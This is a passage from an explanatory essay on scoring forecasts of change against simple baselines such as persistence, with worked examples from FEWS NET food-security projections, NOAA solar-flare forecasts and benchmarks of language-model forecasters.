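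*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) checks FEWS NET's projections for 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 onwards. It compares each near-term projection with the current assessment in the next report, about four months later. Unlike many evaluations, it also compares the projections with three simple rules, one of them based on the season.

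| Forecast | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Same phase as in the last report | 76% |
| The worse of the last two phases | 74% |
| Same phase as in the same season a year earlier | 67% |

Copying's accuracy of 76% implies that r is about 24%, so phases changed more often here than in most of the earlier examples. The two-point lead means that, for every 100 projections, FEWS NET named about two more changes correctly than it predicted in stable cases. Under the accuracy identity, very different forecasters could have this lead. If FEWS NET never predicted a change in a stable case, it named the right phase in only 8% of the changed cases. If it predicted a change in 10% of the stable cases, it named the right phase in 40% of the changed cases, and if it did so in 20%, it named the right phase in 72%. The published accuracies don't show which of these is closest,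 and rounding makes the lead itself uncertain by about a point.

Forecasting the worse of the last two phases is two points less accurate than copying the last phase, but it correctly predicts some deteriorations, which copying never does. The two forecasts differ only in areas that have just improved, where the first predicts a return to the worse phase. Some of those areas do relapse, but more of them stay improved, so accuracy falls overall.

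Bertetti and colleagues describe most of FEWS NET's errors as minor, with 98.7% within one phase. It isn't clear whether this is a share of the errors or of all projections, but either way at least 94% of the errors were of a single phase. This is only weakly reassuring, because the phase usually changes one step at a time. A forecaster who copies the last phase and misses a move from stressed to crisis is also off by only one phase, and for many aid agencies that move is the most important one to foresee.

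Accuracy varied widely between countries, from 57% in Somalia and 60% in South Sudan to about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon. Bertetti and colleagues point out that Uganda is food secure most of the time, so a forecast of Phase 1 there is usually right. Judging FEWS NET's skill in each country therefore also requires the accuracy of copying the last phase, which could match or exceed FEWS NET's accuracy in Uganda but be well below it in Somalia.

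Scores were low in Somalia in late 2019 because a long drought ended in far heavier rain than forecasters had expected, and the floods drove people from their homes. In South Sudan, outbreaks of violence caused most of the errors. The largest drop in accuracy came in mid-2020, when FEWS NET overestimated the immediate harm from Covid-19 and projected emergencies in Yemen and Sudan that did not occur. Copying the last label would have avoided these false predictions of change.

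*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) had earlier reported a higher accuracy of 84% across 25 countries between 2009 and 2020. Accuracy fell sharply as food insecurity got worse, and the projected phases tended to be too severe. Backer and Billing scored squares on a map, so a large area in one phase counts many times. Bertetti and colleagues scored each combination of district and livelihood zone once (a livelihood zone is an area where people get food and income in similar ways). They also used different years and a shorter-range projection, so the drop from 84% to 78% doesn't show that FEWS NET got worse.

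### Two forecasters in Somalia

In *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (2026), Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues compared FEWS NET and IPC projections for Somalia between 2017 and 2025. For each district, they took the phase that covered most of it and checked whether the projection matched a later assessment by the same organisation.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct phase | 61.8% | 64.5% |
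| Projected phase too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projected phase too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Errors of only one phase | 93.3% | 96.9% |
| Average projected phase | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| Average assessed phase | 2.26 | 2.28 |

The small difference in accuracy is weak evidence of which organisation forecasts better. FEWS NET's projections were generally made four to eight months ahead, and most of the IPC's were made two to five months ahead. The researchers could also match only 12 IPC projections with assessments, compared with 24 for FEWS NET. They did not compare either organisation's projections with copying the last label, so we don't know whether either did better than that.

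The direction of the errors is more revealing, because the errors from repeating the last phase nearly cancel out over a long series. Such a forecast is too low each time the phase rises and too high each time it falls, and the rises and falls must balance unless the series ends far from where it started. In Somalia, FEWS NET's projections averaged 0.17 phases above its assessments, so whatever its accuracy, it was not just repeating the last phase and must often have projected a worse one.

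Some of the overestimates may still be errors that copying the last label would also produce. The largest errors came near the end of major droughts or just after, and Seyffer and colleagues suggest that the projections overestimated how long the droughts' effects would last. A projection that keeps a district in crisis after the rains return has missed an improvement, but the published error counts combine these cases with false warnings of deterioration.

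FEWS NET and the IPC both did worst on the phases that matter most for aid. Agreement fell below 50% for Phases 3 and 4. When either organisation projected an emergency, a milder phase followed more often than an emergency did. FEWS NET also projected emergency or famine far more often than the IPC, including for 20% to 30% of months in some southern and central districts, compared with 0% to 10% for the IPC.

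### Studies that score the transitions

*How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) covers FEWS NET's projections for Ethiopia from 2011 to mid-2017. Accuracy was high overall but mixed when areas moved from food security into crisis. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extends the work to the Greater Horn of Africa, where FEWS NET tended to predict transitions into or out of crisis more accurately in areas where they were more frequent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that forecasters understand the causes better in those areas. Part of the pattern could also be arithmetic, since change precision rises with the change rate even if a forecaster's skill stays the same.

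*Forecasting transitions in the state of food security with machine learning* (Westerveld, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to predict whether food security in each livelihood zone in Ethiopia would deteriorate, improve or stay the same. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) also describes these three classes. The 2021 model's macro-F1 was 0.51 at three months ahead and 0.61 at seven. Its F1 for deteriorations was at least twice that of the best baseline, but that baseline was a "dummy" classifier that ignores the inputs, so it was easy to beat. The macro-F1 also includes the easy "no change" class. If the F1 for "no change" were 0.9, for example, a macro-F1 of 0.51 would mean an average F1 of only 0.32 for deteriorations and improvements.

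Westerveld's *Modelling Food Insecurity in Ethiopia*, an earlier master's thesis, reports a macro-F1 of 0.637 for FEWS NET's predictions of transitions and 0.526 for a machine-learning model. On improvements alone, FEWS NET scored 0.498 and the model 0.506. These scores allow a rough estimate of the share of deteriorations FEWS NET foresaw. If the average covers the same three classes, FEWS NET's three F1 scores add up to 1.911. Subtracting 0.498 for improvements and at most 1 for no change leaves at least 0.41 for deteriorations. An F1 of 0.41 requires a capture rate of at least 26%, even if every warning was right. So in this data FEWS NET foresaw at least a quarter of the deteriorations, and perhaps many more. The same calculation for the model gives a minimum F1 of only 0.07, too low to be informative.

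Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) give the most direct figures in *Predicting Food‐Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*. They trained a model on data from Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia for 2009 to 2019 and tested it on the years up to 2022. They counted a crisis onset each time a district moved from below Phase 3 to Phase 3 or above, so a crisis lasting several assessments counted once. The test period had 153 onsets.

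| Main livelihood | Onsets | Model's capture rate, up to 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | 96 | 20% |
| Herding and farming | 22 | 20% to 50% |
| Crop farming | 35 | 0% |

Overall, the model predicted roughly 15% to 20% of the onsets, but it explained more than 60% of the variance in the phases at the same range. Judged by the second figure alone, it would have seemed much more useful as an early warning. It beat copying the last phase on that measure too.

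In herding areas, the model raised a false alarm on about 5% of the occasions when no crisis began. With 82 districts and ten to twelve assessments each, that means around 40 false alarms and 19 correct ones, so only about one alarm in three was right. Busker and colleagues scored strictly, though, and counted a prediction as wrong if it placed the start of a crisis one assessment too early.

Busker and colleagues scored FEWS NET's outlooks in the same way. In the two kinds of herding area, FEWS NET had capture rates similar to the model's but more false alarms. In crop-farming areas, where the model predicted none of the onsets, FEWS NET predicted between about 25% and 65% of them up to three months ahead. Busker and colleagues suggest that FEWS NET's crop monitoring and its forecasts of weather and soil moisture explain the difference. These percentages are rough because they come from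 35 onsets over a few unusual years, but they give evidence of how often deteriorations were predicted, which an overall accuracy of 78% can't.

The model's worst failure was in Tigray, northern Ethiopia, where food insecurity rose rapidly after war broke out in November 2020. The conflict data showed a clear signal three months before the crisis appeared in the phases, but the model did not respond to it. The war was the largest conflict in the region's records, so the model had no comparable case to learn from.

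### A larger data set, with the same gap

In the most recent large study, *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) set out to forecast deteriorations but ended up measuring something else. They assembled monthly data on 80 countries and began with three yes-or-no targets: whether an area would be in Phase 3 or above, whether it would be in Phase 4 or above, and whether it would move into crisis or deeper into one. The third, which they call "crisis escalation", occurred in only 2% to 5% of test cases.

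In a first experiment that left out the last known phase as an input, the models performed well enough only on the first target, and the rest of the study focuses on that target. But an area already in crisis tends to stay there, so repeating the last known phase does well on it. The table shows results three months ahead for TabPFN, the better of the two main models. Other researchers had pretrained it for tabular data.

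| Phases from | Areas | TabPFN, accuracy | Copying, accuracy | TabPFN, Brier score | Copying, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC | all | 87% | 84% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| FEWS NET | all | 90% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| IPC | only those that ever change | 78% | 74% | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours the models in this comparison, because copying the last label always gives probabilities of 0 or 1 and so receives the full penalty whenever it is wrong.

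Testing only on areas that change at some point helps, but it doesn't isolate the changes. An area that changes once or twice stays the same the rest of the time, so copying the last phase is still right 74% of the time in these areas on IPC phases and about 80% on FEWS NET phases. On the FEWS NET phases in these areas, copying had an F1 for crisis of 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 of both main models. None of these figures measures how many moves into crisis the models predicted.

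To find out, an evaluator needs each area's last assessed phase, its projected phase and the phase that followed. This is the land-use modellers' three-map comparison, with phases instead of land types. FEWS NET already publishes all three, so an evaluator could calculate its capture rate and precision for deteriorations from the same files that Bertetti and colleagues used to calculate its accuracy.

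### When a warning changes the outcome

Even a full count of foreseen deteriorations could misjudge hunger forecasts, because a warning can bring food aid. If the aid keeps an area out of crisis, the next assessment makes the warning look like a false alarm. Tornado forecasts don't have this problem, because a warning cannot stop a tornado.

Suppose FEWS NET projects that ten areas in Phase 2 will move to Phase 3, and without extra aid all ten would do so. Aid arrives and keeps six of them in Phase 2. Four of the forecast changes then count as correct and six as false, so change precision is 40% instead of 100%. A rule that copies the last phase is scored as correct for the six areas that stayed in Phase 2, so a more effective response to the warning makes the forecaster look worse compared with that rule.

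Projections of this kind do release money. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* describes a Somali Red Crescent drought plan that uses FEWS NET's projections as one of its triggers and went into action in January 2025. But Seyffer and colleagues think such early action is unlikely to explain much of the overestimation in Somalia, because there was too little of it during the period they studied. Machefer and colleagues put funding for such schemes at only 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025. Ordinary food aid is far larger, though, and can lower the phase just as well. Backer and Billing found that differences in humanitarian response appeared to be connected to FEWS NET's pattern of errors.

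The effect depends on how much aid the forecaster expected. If a projection already allows for planned deliveries, only aid beyond those deliveries makes a sound warning look false, and if planned aid fails to arrive, conditions can deteriorate more than the forecaster projected. In February, FEWS NET (2026) reported that aid was holding some areas of Ethiopia at Phase 2, but it expected ration cuts and delivery problems to leave too little aid to offset the seasonal deterioration.

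FEWS NET's maps allow a partial check. Busker and colleagues explain that an exclamation mark beside a phase means the area would probably be one phase worse without significant food assistance. An evaluator could score the projections twice, once against the recorded phases and once with a phase added wherever the mark appears. In the example, the second scoring would count all six warnings as correct. That scoring would be too generous if the forecaster had already allowed for the aid, and the mark is a judgement by the organisation whose forecasts are being tested. The two results would therefore give a rough range for the effect of aid rather than a corrected score.

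## Which simple forecasts should a model have to beat, and by how much?

FEWS NET's projections were two points more accurate than repeating the last phase, but eleven points more accurate than repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier. How much a model improves on a simple forecast depends on which forecast it is compared with. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide for weather forecasters, therefore distinguishes accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference such as chance or persistence.

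Forecasters usually express this as a skill score:

skill score = (model's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score).

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes the skill score as a model's gain over the baseline divided by the gain a perfect forecast would make. A perfect model scores 100%, one that matches the baseline scores zero, and one that does worse than the baseline scores below zero.

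When the score is accuracy and the baseline is persistence, the bottom of the fraction is the change rate r, and the formula reduces to

skill over persistence = (correctly named changes − false changes) / all changes.

The invented model's skill is (15 − 20)/50, or −10%. The same forecasts have a skill of 91% when the baseline is always naming level 1, which is right 39.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa is also a skill score, with chance agreement as the baseline.

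### From the commonest label to the transition table

The table below shows the scores of five baselines on the invented data. For a label with several levels, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and outcome across levels. The last column shows the skill of a hypothetical model with a Brier score of 0.090.

| Baseline | What it uses | Brier score | Skill of the model |
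|---|---|---|---|
| Always level 1 | the commonest level | 1.210 | 93% |
| Long-run frequencies | how common each level is | 0.702 | 87% |
| Persistence | the last level | 0.100 | 10% |
| Persistence as a probability | the last level and r | 0.097 | 7% |
| Transition table | the last level and what usually follows it | 0.096 | 6% |

If a model beats a forecast that always predicts the most common label, that shows only that the model uses some information about the individual case. The last label provides enough information to do this, since copying it has an accuracy skill score of 92% relative to always predicting level 1.

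For probability forecasts, the equivalent baseline is the long-run frequency of each level, which meteorologists call climatology. In the invented data, it gives level 1 a probability of 39.5% on every occasion, level 2 a probability of 30.1%, and so on. The frequencies should be local, because pooling places with different frequencies can misstate skill (Hamill and Juras, 2006). Suppose one region is in crisis 90% of the time and another 10%. A forecaster who always gives each region its own frequency has a yes-or-no Brier score of 0.09, while always forecasting the pooled frequency of 50% scores 0.25. Measured against the pooled baseline, the forecaster appears to have a skill of 64% without knowing anything about when a crisis will start or end.

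Frequencies can also drift. Solar flares follow a cycle of about 11 years, so a frequency averaged over decades is too high in quiet years and too low in active ones. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II* (2019) therefore also scored operational forecasts against the flare frequency over the previous 120 days.

For a seasonal series, another baseline repeats the label from the same point in the previous cycle. A model that beats it has learned more than the seasonal pattern. This baseline is harder to beat than persistence on some series and easier on others. It was easier to beat for food-security phases, but in *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial sensor readings, repeating the latest value gave errors 22% larger on average than repeating the value from the previous season. Some of the benchmark's tasks have no season, so the two baselines are identical on those tasks.

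Beating persistence on accuracy shows that a model's correctly named changes outnumber its false ones. On a score for probabilities, it shows less, because a model can beat persistence just by being less sure. To remove this advantage, an analyst can give the last label a probability of 1 − r. For a yes-or-no label the Brier score is then

(1 − r) × r² + r × (1 − r)² = r(1 − r),

whereas plain persistence scores r. A model that beats r(1 − r) must have some idea of when a change is more likely than usual, or after which label.

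This correction shrinks the measured skill of the crisis forecasts by Machefer and colleagues. On IPC phases, their best model's Brier score is 38% better than copying's. Stated as a probability, copying would have scored about 0.13 instead of 0.16, which reduces the model's skill to about 25%. On FEWS NET phases, the same correction cuts its skill from 20% to 11%. The model still beats copying in both cases, but nearly half of its apparent lead on the FEWS NET phases came from the baseline's overconfidence. For forecasts of quantities, *IND-Eval* makes a similar correction by placing intervals around the repeated value, with widths based on the baseline's past errors.

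The transition table goes further by giving each last label its own probabilities for the next label. A model that beats it must have learned something beyond what usually follows the last label. Although the table is small, it is hard to beat, and in the intensive-care study it was more accurate than any of the neural networks. The analyst has to estimate its probabilities from earlier data. The figure of 0.096 above uses probabilities estimated from the same 1,000 cases it is scored on, so it slightly overstates the table's performance.

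Some series need a baseline that uses more than the last value. In *Forecasting Changes in UK Interest Rates*, Chevapatrakul, Kim and Mizen (2007) predicted whether the Bank of England would cut, hold or raise its rate each month. The Bank usually held, but one rise tended to follow another. They therefore compared their models with two simple forecasts, one that repeats the last rate and one that repeats the last change. They also rescaled balanced accuracy so that any constant forecast, such as a "stopped clock" that always predicts a hold, scores zero.

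In *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, Knaff and Landsea (1997) fitted the best statistical combination of persistence, recent trend and climatology, deliberately leaving out physics. They offered the result as the "no-skill" forecast that more sophisticated methods should have to beat.

### Why the hardest baseline is the right one

Meteorologists generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive forecast. Allan Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, complained that this agreement had little effect on practice. Researchers had known for about 30 years when persistence beats climatology, and that a mixture of the two beats either, but forecasters kept choosing one or the other.

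For a yes-or-no label the conditions are short. Let b be the share of occasions on which the event happens, let v = b(1 − b), and let ρ be the correlation between one label and the next. The Brier scores are

- long-run frequency: v
- persistence: 2v(1 − ρ)
- the best mixture: v(1 − ρ²)

Persistence beats the long-run frequency only if ρ is above 0.5. The best mixture of the two gives a weight of ρ to the last label and 1 − ρ to the long-run frequency, and it is never worse than either forecast alone. With two labels, this mixture gives the same forecasts as the transition table.

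Murphy expected skill scores for many kinds of weather forecast to fall if forecasters adopted the mixture. Solar flares show by how much.

### Twenty-six years of solar-flare forecasts

A solar flare is a burst of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio signals and endanger astronauts. For each of the next three days, the US government's Space Weather Prediction Center publishes the probability of at least one M-class flare and the probability of at least one of the stronger X-class flares. Its forecasters start from historical flare rates for each type of sunspot group and use their judgement to adjust them.

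Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked these forecasts on 9,828 days. M-class flares occurred on 20.6% of the days and X-class flares on 2.6%. They compared the official forecast with persistence and with several statistical models that use only the number of days since the last flare and the sunspot number. They retrained these models every month on earlier data alone. They concluded that the official forecast does not outperform these baselines.

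For M-class flares a day ahead, the official forecast and persistence had nearly equal yes-or-no results. When a forecast of 50% or more was counted as a warning, the official forecast had a recall of 53% and a precision of 62%, while persistence had 57% for both. Both methods had a critical success index of 0.40.

The probabilities give a different result. The official forecast had a Brier score of 0.11 and persistence had 0.18, which gives the official forecast a skill of 39%. But because ρ is about 0.46, the long-run frequency is a better reference than persistence. It scores 0.163, which reduces the skill to 33%. The best mixture of the two forecasts a 57% chance of a flare after a flare day and 11% after a quiet day, and it scores 0.129. The official forecast still beats this mixture, but with a skill of about 15%, less than half its skill against persistence. Because the published score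 has only two decimals, the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

The official forecast looks worst for X-class flares. The table gives results for forecasts made a day ahead. Peirce's measure is recall minus the share of quiet days with a warning.

| Forecast | Warns at | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Peirce's measure | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 50% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
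| Persistence | – | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Official | 5% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Average of baselines | 26% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In the first two rows, persistence correctly predicts 21% of the flare days (roughly 53), and the official forecast only 8% (roughly 20). But all the flare days persistence predicted came the day after another X-class day, so none was the start of an episode.

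Persistence also owes its lead to the 50% threshold, which well-calibrated forecasts seldom reach for an event this rare. An X-class flare follows an X-class day only about 21% of the time, but persistence forecasts one with certainty. If it gave the actual frequencies, 21% after a flare day and 2% after a quiet one, it would be a better probability forecast in every respect, but its recall at the 50% threshold would be zero.

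Camporeale and Berger set aside the official forecast's better Brier score, 0.02 against 0.04 for persistence, because rare events make Brier scores look good, and they point out that never expecting a flare scores 0.026. This is a fair reason not to treat 0.02 as a good score in itself, but it doesn't explain away a difference between two forecasts for the same days. Rounding is a more serious problem. Persistence stated as frequencies would score about 0.024, and a published 0.02 could mean anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so these figures can't show which is better. The area under the ROC curve is more informative, at 0.87 for the official forecast, 0.60 for persistence and 0.80 for the average of the baselines.

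### What a 5% threshold means

The lower rows of the table come from a second analysis, in which Camporeale and Berger set each forecast's threshold to maximise its Peirce's measure. For the official X-class forecast, this threshold was 5%. Recall rose to 93%, but the forecast issued warnings on about one day in three, and 93% of those warnings were false. It caught more flares than the baselines did on average and issued warnings on fewer quiet days.

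Persistence still has a higher critical success index than the official forecast, 0.12 against 0.07. But the 5% threshold was the best for a different measure, and 50% wasn't the best for any. The index would probably peak between the two. A fairer test would choose the threshold at which the official forecast predicts flares as often as persistence does, on about 254 days, and then count how many flares each predicts correctly. Camporeale and Berger don't report this comparison.

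They read the low thresholds as a sign of poor calibration because they expect a well-calibrated forecast to have its best threshold near 50%. But under Peirce's measure, if a forecast's stated probabilities match the real frequencies, its best threshold is the base rate, which is the overall share of flare days. Suppose a forecaster issues a warning for one more day, on which the chance of a flare is p. Expected recall rises by p divided by the number of flare days, and the expected share of quiet days with a warning rises by (1 − p) divided by the number of quiet days. The extra warning improves the measure if the first increase is larger than the second, which happens when p is above the base rate.

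*Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) proves this and checks it on published flare models. In the relatively reliable models, the best threshold was within 0.05 of the base rate, while in four others it was between 0.15 and 0.39 away. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) shows the same within one family of models. The best threshold for M-class flares was about 50% in the original version. In the version designed to give reliable probabilities, it was 3.2%, which was the base rate in that data.

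The official thresholds fit the rule well. The best one for M-class flares was 20%, close to the base rate of 20.6%. For X-class flares, the forecasters use only certain values, starting with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so a threshold at the base rate of 2.6% picks out the same days as one at 5%. Reliable forecasts must fit the rule, but fitting it doesn't prove that forecasts are reliable. When Camporeale and Berger compared forecast and observed frequencies, they found that X-class forecasts above about 20% were too high, which is the opposite of the under-confidence they infer from the threshold.

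Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement over the optimal naive prediction and show that this prediction depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on the base rate. With the X-class frequencies above, copying yesterday is the best rule based on yesterday alone if a missed flare is between about 4 and 47 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the best such rule is never to warn, and above it the best is always to warn. For an astronaut's safety officer, the ratio could well be above that range, and the baseline to beat would then be always warning rather than persistence.

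### The first flare after a quiet month

Camporeale and Berger also examined a case that persistence cannot predict, an X-class flare after more than 30 days without one. Of the 7,058 days that followed such a quiet period, 66 had an X-class flare. With the 5% threshold, the official forecast warned of 56 of these and missed 10. It also warned of a flare on 1,257 days that had none.

They call these results concerning because a single missed flare could kill an astronaut and 95% of the warnings were false. Both problems matter for planning a spacewalk, but the warnings still caught 56 flares, while persistence caught none. The same number of warnings issued at random over those days would have caught about 12.

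Random warnings are easy to beat, however. Flares cluster around the peak of the solar cycle, so a rule that warned whenever sunspots were numerous would also do better than chance. Camporeale and Berger had already fitted such a rule, a logistic regression on the sunspot number, but they give no results for it on these days. Comparing the forecasters with it would show how much they add to what the solar cycle alone predicts.

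The official forecast was poor at predicting the opposite change, from flares back to calm. In the three days after an X-class flare, it correctly gave the all-clear on only 38 of 614 quiet occasions. The 5% threshold explains much of this. Flares recurred on about 20% of the occasions in this set, so a reliable forecast would usually stay above the threshold and keep the warning in force. A planner who needs to know when it is safe to go outside would have to choose a higher threshold for that decision and accept more missed flares.

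### How many changes does a test need?

The invented model captured 20 of 50 changes, or 40%. If the analyst treats the changes as independent, the 95% interval for the true capture rate runs from about 28% to 54%. Another 10,000 stable cases would not narrow it at all, because the capture rate is a share of the changed cases only. The other measures are just as uncertain:

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
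|---|---|---|---|
| Change-capture rate | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| Destination accuracy | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| Change precision | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| False-change rate | 20 of 950 | 2.1% | 1.4% to 3.2% |

An analyst needs about 370 changes to estimate a capture rate near 40% to within five percentage points. That takes 7,400 cases if 5% of them change, and 37,000 if 1% do. Even 27 years of daily solar data contain only 66 first flares after a quiet month, so the official forecast's capture rate of 85% on those days has an interval from about 74% to 92%.

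These intervals are usually too narrow, because changes come in clusters. One drought can push ten districts into crisis in the same month, and a model that predicts the drought gets all ten right. Suppose the 50 changes came from ten regions, five in each, and results within a region had a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the number of changes by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 changes count as about 17 independent ones. The interval for the capture rate then runs from about 21% to 63%.

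Analysts deal with this by resampling. They draw whole patients, regions or series at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test set. They recalculate the measure, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single cases instead would break up the clusters and understate the uncertainty. If a shock hits many regions at once, the analyst has to draw blocks of time as well. Even a long record can contain few independent blocks. The solar record, for example, has nearly 10,000 days but covers only about two and a half solar cycles.

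Counting a case twice has a similar effect. Camporeale and Berger's all-clear test has 765 entries, three for each of 255 flare days, so a day that came soon after two flares apparently appears twice.

An analyst should compare a model with a baseline in pairs, scoring both forecasts on the same cases and taking the difference case by case. For the invented model and persistence, only 35 of the 1,000 cases affect the difference in accuracy (model minus persistence), which is −0.5 points with an interval from −1.7 to +0.7. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would widen the interval to −2.5 to +1.5. Even the paired interval includes zero, so these data are not enough to tell which forecast is more accurate. If the model had made only 5 false changes, it would have beaten persistence on 15 cases and lost on 5, a lead just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

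*Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (Kubo, Den and Ishii, 2017) reports the difference between the scores of Japan's official flare forecast and those of persistence, with a 95% interval for each difference. Camporeale and Berger give scores without intervals. For M-class flares, their average of the baselines has an F1 of 0.58 and the official forecast they evaluate has 0.57, a gap too small to rank the two.

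No fixed margin over the baseline is enough in every case. The lower end of the paired interval should be above zero, and the model should foresee enough extra changes to be useful to the person who acts on them. When 5% of cases change, one percentage point more accuracy than persistence means a net gain of one in five changes.

### Language models against a forecast of no change

Recent tests of language models as forecasters have begun to include such baselines. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to predict what American households would do next, using 32 tasks from six surveys. The prompts described a household's past answers, its members and the state of the economy. The no-change baseline repeated the household's last answer or, where the task involved a policy or a shock, predicted no response to it.

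| Forecast | Error on quantities, relative to no change | Macro-F1 on categories | Average rank among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, trained on each task | 0.81 | 0.432 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, the best language model | 0.88 | 0.413 | 3.8 |
| No change | 1.00 | 0.315 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest language model | 1.30 | 0.346 | 13.5 |

A model's skill over persistence is one minus its relative error, so Fable 5.1 had a skill of 12% on quantities such as spending and earnings. Overall, 11 of the 13 language models ranked above the no-change baseline.

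The margin on categories is less impressive than it looks. Several of these tasks involve forecasting the status, a month later, of people who all start with the same status, such as the unemployed. Repeating the last answer then gives everyone the same forecast, and a constant forecast scores low on macro-F1. About half of the unemployed were still unemployed a month later, so the no-change forecast was right about half the time, but with three possible outcomes its macro-F1 would be only about 0.22. The three leading language models did nearly the same, predicting continued unemployment for 94% to 100% of these people and missing everyone who left the labour force.

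On the remaining tasks, respondents had stated probabilities, such as their chance of losing a job, and no model beat the baseline of repeating the previous answer. In the four tasks of this kind without a policy change, 26.9% of people gave exactly the same probabilities as before. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had smaller errors than the baseline when the answer had changed, but their errors on unchanged answers outweighed that gain.

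Huang and colleagues resampled the cases 10,000 times and compared the models on the same resamples, which is good practice. But they drew cases individually, and households interviewed in the same quarter face the same economy, so the intervals may be too narrow.

Copying can also mean repeating someone else's probability. ForecastBench, a public contest in predicting future events, takes half its questions from prediction markets and shows entrants the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, calculates that an entrant who submitted that price would score 70.9 on the contest's index, where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they scored lower than copying it would have.

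Dominus then compared 527 entrants with the market, question by question. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better, which is about as many as chance alone would produce among the 90 entrants not clearly worse than the market. They were an AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of expert human forecasters. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so their results are more credible than if they had been picked afterwards.

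*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used a similar baseline on 400 ForecastBench questions. The baseline gives the market price where there is one and a historical frequency elsewhere, and it scored 69.9. Four leading systems scored between 69.5 and 70.8, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall. Murphy's system, which searches the web and revises a written summary of the evidence as it goes, scored 73.8 and was significantly better on both kinds of question. Differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, so comparing systems on different questions would have hidden a four-point lead.

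## Can measures that focus on changes mislead as well?

A forecaster who predicts a change on every occasion has a capture rate of 100% in the invented data, although these forecasts contain no more information than copying the last label. Change precision is only 5%, because just 50 of the 1,000 predicted changes occur, and the F1 of change is 100/1,050, or 0.10. The invented model captures only 40% of the changes but has a higher F1, 0.44.

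F1 is less reliable for exposing a poor model when changes are common. If r is the change rate, a model that always predicts a change has an F1 of 2r / (1 + r). This rises from 0.10 at a change rate of 5% to 0.39 at 24%, the rate in the FEWS NET phases, and 0.67 at 50%. Readers need this baseline to interpret an F1, just as they need 1 − r, the accuracy of always predicting no change, to interpret an accuracy.

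Destination accuracy doesn't expose this forecaster either. Suppose it always predicts the most common move from the last level: from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4, and from 4 to 3. According to the transition table, it would predict the new level correctly in 11 + 10 + 7 + 6 = 34 of the 50 changes. Its destination accuracy would be 68%, more than twice the invented model's 30%, but its overall accuracy would be 3.4%.

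Destination accuracy and the capture rate don't count false changes, but the false-change rate, which is 100% here, reveals the problem. A subtler version of this problem arises when an analyst takes a score that works well across all cases and averages it over only the changed ones.

### Judging forecasters only after the event

People often judge forecasters this way after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, cite the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in Italy in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeal. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, gained a reputation for foresight. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is to always predict one. Lerch and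 colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

They demonstrate it with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a part that can be known in advance and a part that can't. The outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the knowable part accounts for a third of their variance. The "perfect" forecaster uses the knowable part correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, so it always forecasts 0. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

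The table shows two kinds of error, and lower is better for both. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the ranked probability score to quantities by adding up the squared errors at every possible cut point instead of at only a few.

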